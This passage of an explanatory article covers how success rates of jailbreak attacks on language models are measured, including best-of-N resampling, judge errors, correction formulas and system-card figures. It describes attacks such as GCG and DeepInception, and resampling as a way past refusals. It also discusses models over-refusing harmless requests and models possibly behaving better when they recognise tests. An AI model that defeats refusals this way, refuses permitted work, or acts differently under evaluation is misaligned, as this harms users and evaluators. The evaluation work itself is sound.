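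Hendrycks and Gimpel did try to evade one of their own detectors, which also relied on the model's confidence. They required each adversarial image to have a confidence pattern close to that of ordinary images. Under the loosest version of this requirement, they succeeded for 83% of images, though the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.43 to 1.38. An attacker who can see which inputs raise an alarm could look for such images by trial and error, without gradients.

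Both 2026 studies used published attacks that did not adapt to the detectors, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false positive rates don't depend on the attacker. A black-box tester with suitable harmless inputs can therefore measure a detector's false alarms more reliably than its protection against someone trying to get past it.

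## Success rates for attacks on language models

An evaluator can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing the classifier's label with the true one. Attacks on language models are harder to check because the output is text. The attacker usually wants a response that the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, and many different responses would qualify. The output is also partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next.

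A judge has to read each response and decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or another language model with written instructions. An outside tester needs only the model's text output, so attack success rates are easy to measure in a black-box setting. But they depend heavily on the number of attempts, the judge and the choice of requests.

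### Goals, conditions and success criteria

A success rate from a test is an estimate, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often fail to say what it estimates. In their account, the goals, the conditions and the success criterion together define the quantity. The goals are the harmful requests the evaluator cares about, and the test set is a sample of them. The conditions include the attacker's resources, the model's settings and the number of attempts. The success criterion settles which responses count as forbidden. For a single attempt, the quantity is

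α = P[s(R, x) = 1]

where x is a request drawn at random from the goals, R is the model's response under the stated conditions, and s is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not.

Two measured rates can be meaningfully compared only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical analogy. If 65% of patients were alive two years after starting a new treatment and 40% were alive three years after starting the old one, nobody could conclude that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

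Attack success rate is usually a share of inputs for classifiers but a share of goals for language models, which makes the name misleading for language models. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates, and each template works on a different ten requests. Then 10% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and the best single template also succeeds on 10% of requests. But every request succeeds with some template, so the share of goals achieved is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found one study that used "Top-1" for the rate of the best single template and another that used it for the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds. In this example, the two definitions would give 10% and 100%.

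### Repeated attempts

If an attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The table shows how quickly small probabilities grow:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
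|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison of two attacks by Huang and colleagues. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established attack called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The researchers ran it for 500 steps, then generated one response to the final prompt. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The researchers generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392, and submitted that one to the judge.

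The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response succeeds, so the figures don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances as well, by testing the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

They also ran their own experiment to see whether the sampling settings mattered, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. One important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses began to rise at much lower temperatures.

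Two settings can have the same average p over requests, and so the same single-attempt success rate, but different success rates over many attempts. Suppose that under one setting 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% for one attempt and still 20% for 49. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is again 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Higher temperatures moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker has many attempts.

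#### Resampling as a baseline

An attack that gets many attempts should at least beat sending the plain request equally often. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best jailbreak reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from that comparison and drew 50 responses to each plain request from the same model, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

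The scores of 0.83 and 0.88 came from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that an unequal number of attempts could account for much of the apparent advantage of those jailbreaks.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the same idea at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. With one response per request, no request succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

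#### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also compared two jailbreaks on another small model, Vicuna 7B. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it could generate up to 25 responses per request. When the researchers allowed both methods five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The rewriting method also ran only one search instead of five, so the reversal may not be due entirely to the number of responses.

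Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but overtook it by the fifteenth. Evaluators should therefore plot success against the number of attempts, as they should with queries to a classifier.

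Testing thousands of attempts is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate later points on the curve from earlier ones. They assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each request. If S(n) is the success rate after n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] · (n / N)^a

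where a comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many requests have a p close to zero. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a = 0.3. The formula predicts 80% within 1,000. If every request had the same p, the prediction would be over 99.9%. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The fit applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

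Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measure p for individual attacks instead. They ran each of 384 attack prompts 50 times against the same system. Most rarely worked, but some succeeded much more often. A single run of each prompt gives the same average but can't distinguish a reliable attack from a lucky one.

The number of attempts to allow depends on the attacker. Someone with an automated script can make thousands, so Feng and colleagues consider single-attempt rates an underestimate of real risk. But a success rate over many attempts assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful response, which is easy for insults or for code that the attacker can run, but may be hard for someone who wants dangerous technical instructions and lacks the expertise to tell good ones from bad.

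### Judges that disagree

The three judges in Nguyen and colleagues' study were a keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B. The language model scored how specific and convincing each response was, with an automatic zero for refusals. These are the average success rates of four of the eight attacks on three models:

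| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

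No judge was consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier recorded no successes for DeepInception and Qwen3-30B recorded many. Some of the disagreement comes from different criteria. For example, a useless recipe counts as a success if the criterion is any willingness to comply, but not if it is usable help. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which judge is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check the judges against.

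Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A specialised classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The ratio of the measured success rate to the true one is recall divided by precision. On these responses, the classifier would therefore overstate the success rate by about 17%, while the chat model with the lowest recall would give less than a tenth of the true rate.

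*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses to five attacks on four open models, and found that specialised judges did little better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to all responses. It is still relevant to success rates, because the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes.

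### The effect of judge error on the measured rate

Let α be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's rates, with successful attacks as the positive class. The judge flags a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose the true success rate α is 1%, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are real successes, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 failures. The measured success rate is 585 / 10,000 = 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 15% of the flagged responses are real successes.

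The error also makes differences between models look smaller. If a second model has a true rate of 2%, twice that of the first, its measured rate is 6.7%, only about 15% higher than the first model's.

When the true success rate is high, the same judge understates it, because missed successes outnumber false ones. If α is 90%, the measured rate is 81.5%. The two errors cancel when α = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one-third for this judge. Attacks on strong models usually have low success rates, so false positives are the greater concern. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends a judge with a low FPR, on the grounds that it is better to understate every attack's success somewhat than to count harmless responses as jailbreaks. In its comparison of judges with expert labels, a keyword rule had an FPR of 23%, and one classifier missed 74% of jailbreaks.

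Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50%, where the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which two judges ranked two models in opposite orders. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

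#### False positives over many attempts

Repeated attempts increase the chance that the judge will count a failed attack as a success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attack that never works could then appear to succeed on about 40% of requests.

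*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in best-of-N attacks, which try up to 10,000 variations of a request and stop when the judge flags a response. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged responses counts as a success if even one of them is real. If 15% of flagged responses are real and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses to the same request give an 80% chance of at least one real success. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

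A panel of judges can also reduce false positives. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. If each judge had an FPR of 5% and their errors were independent, the panel would wrongly count about 3 in 100,000 failed attacks as successes. The real figure is probably higher, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but not with people.

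### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for α gives

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The evaluator has people label a sample of responses, estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from their labels, and puts both into the formula.

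*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires a judge that is better than guessing (TPR > FPR). The correction also becomes unreliable when the true rate is low. If the evaluator estimated the FPR in the example at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be slightly below zero. Errors of this size are normal, because an FPR estimate from 500 failed responses has a standard error of about one percentage point.

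Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here m is the measured rate, n is the number of test responses, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. With 10,000 test responses, 500 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the standard error in the example is about 1.2 percentage points, and a simple 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.3%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so the evaluator should label more failed attacks rather than collect more test responses, which would hardly help.

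Another limit is that TPR and FPR may differ between the labelled responses and the test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of successes changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, questions whether they do. Fiedler had two judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could reverse their ranking, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct answer.

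Those were exam answers, not jailbreaks, but responses to different attacks probably vary even more. Evaluators should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. If the published rate counts a request as a success when any of K attempts succeeds, they should also check the judge's final decisions on whole requests, because its error rates for single responses don't apply.

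### Requests that are not harmful

Success rates are misleading if the test requests are harmless, even with a perfect judge of compliance. The resampling experiment used 160 requests written for another study, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. With one plain attempt each, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories at least 80% did.

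Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering many of the requests would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One request in the adult content category was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" They compared the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't include enough detail for the model to do it. If a model refused only the clear violation and answered the other nine requests, the "success rate" in this category would be 90%.

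The same problem affects the 0.83 success rate from resampling, since some of those successes must have been acceptable answers. It also undermines comparisons between categories. A higher rate for political requests than for requests about crime may only mean that the political requests were milder.

### What zero successes show

Strong models sometimes resist every attack in a test. If all n independent attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. This "rule of three" also applies to the false-alarm rate of a detector that raises no false alarms. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests, so if every attack fails, the limit is 3/520, or just under 0.6%.

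If every request had a success rate at that limit, 0.57% per attempt, an attacker who tried each one 392 times would succeed on about 90% of them. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every real success. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. If the judge were the chat model in Gao's study that caught 6%, the limit would be nearly 10%.

The attempts may not be independent either, because benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. Kaur (2026) adjusts for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

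#### Safe and unsafe models

Kaur's main argument is that a test without successes is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have behaved differently from a safe one. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a harmful response from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. After n independent trials with no successes,

new odds that the model is unsafe = old odds × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

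The rates in this table are illustrative rather than measured. A campaign is one full attempt by an expert who adapts each prompt to the model's earlier answers.

| Test with no successes | q₁ | q₀ | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 benchmark requests | 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 520 benchmark requests | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 1 expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 expert campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
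| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 (no change) |

The benchmark is useful for fairly common failures but almost useless for rare ones. Even if a safe model never gave a harmful response, the factor in the second row would rise only from 1.3 to 1.7. Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks are not a practical way to rule out very rare failures, and that developers need other kinds of evidence to do so.

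A single campaign can provide more evidence than hundreds of fixed requests, but a high success rate against unsafe models doesn't guarantee that it will. In the last row, the experts succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, so their failure is no evidence of which kind they faced. A campaign in which an expert sends 100 prompts adds only one trial to n, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

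Both q₁ and q₀ are hard to measure. To estimate q₁, evaluators can run the same test on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the test results. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptably safe. If a model recognised tests and behaved better in them, q₁ would also be lower than the evaluator thinks.

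### Single and repeated attempts in system cards

Developers publish many of their success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave separate results for prompt injection by setting, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. On a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on, it succeeded as follows:

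| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | Not given in the article |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

A card that gave only the first figure would greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker, and one that gave only the coding result would suggest no risk at all. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would succeed within 20 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so either some test cases were far harder to attack than others or the attempts were not independent.

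Reports should also specify whether a success rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the chance that a single response is harmful. Publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt would let them calculate both rates.

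An outside tester may be unable to reproduce such figures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because developers change them without notice. It also reports that sending harmful requests for judging often led to account suspensions, which can interrupt a test and bias its results.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests:

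wrongful refusal rate = (harmless requests the model refuses) / (harmless requests)

The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests is a false positive rate, with each refusal counted as an alarm. Suppose model A gives forbidden answers to 2% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones, while model B gives forbidden answers to 1% and refuses 20%. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, B gives ten fewer forbidden answers than A but refuses about 190,000 more harmless requests. Attack success rates alone would not show this trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each forbidden answer could do.

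Anthropic's system cards report both how models respond to harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among the company's recent models. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent models. In cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

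The measured refusal rate on harmless requests depends on which requests the evaluator chooses. The XSTest benchmark has 250 safe prompts designed to test for exaggerated caution. A model is likely to refuse such prompts much more often than everyday requests, so its refusal rate on them is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how many users will be refused.

Refusals can also affect tests unrelated to attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers dealt with Claude Fable 5, which passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Tests of attacks on such a system should make the same distinction, because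 either model may give a forbidden answer, and the second may give a useful answer to a request that the first declines.
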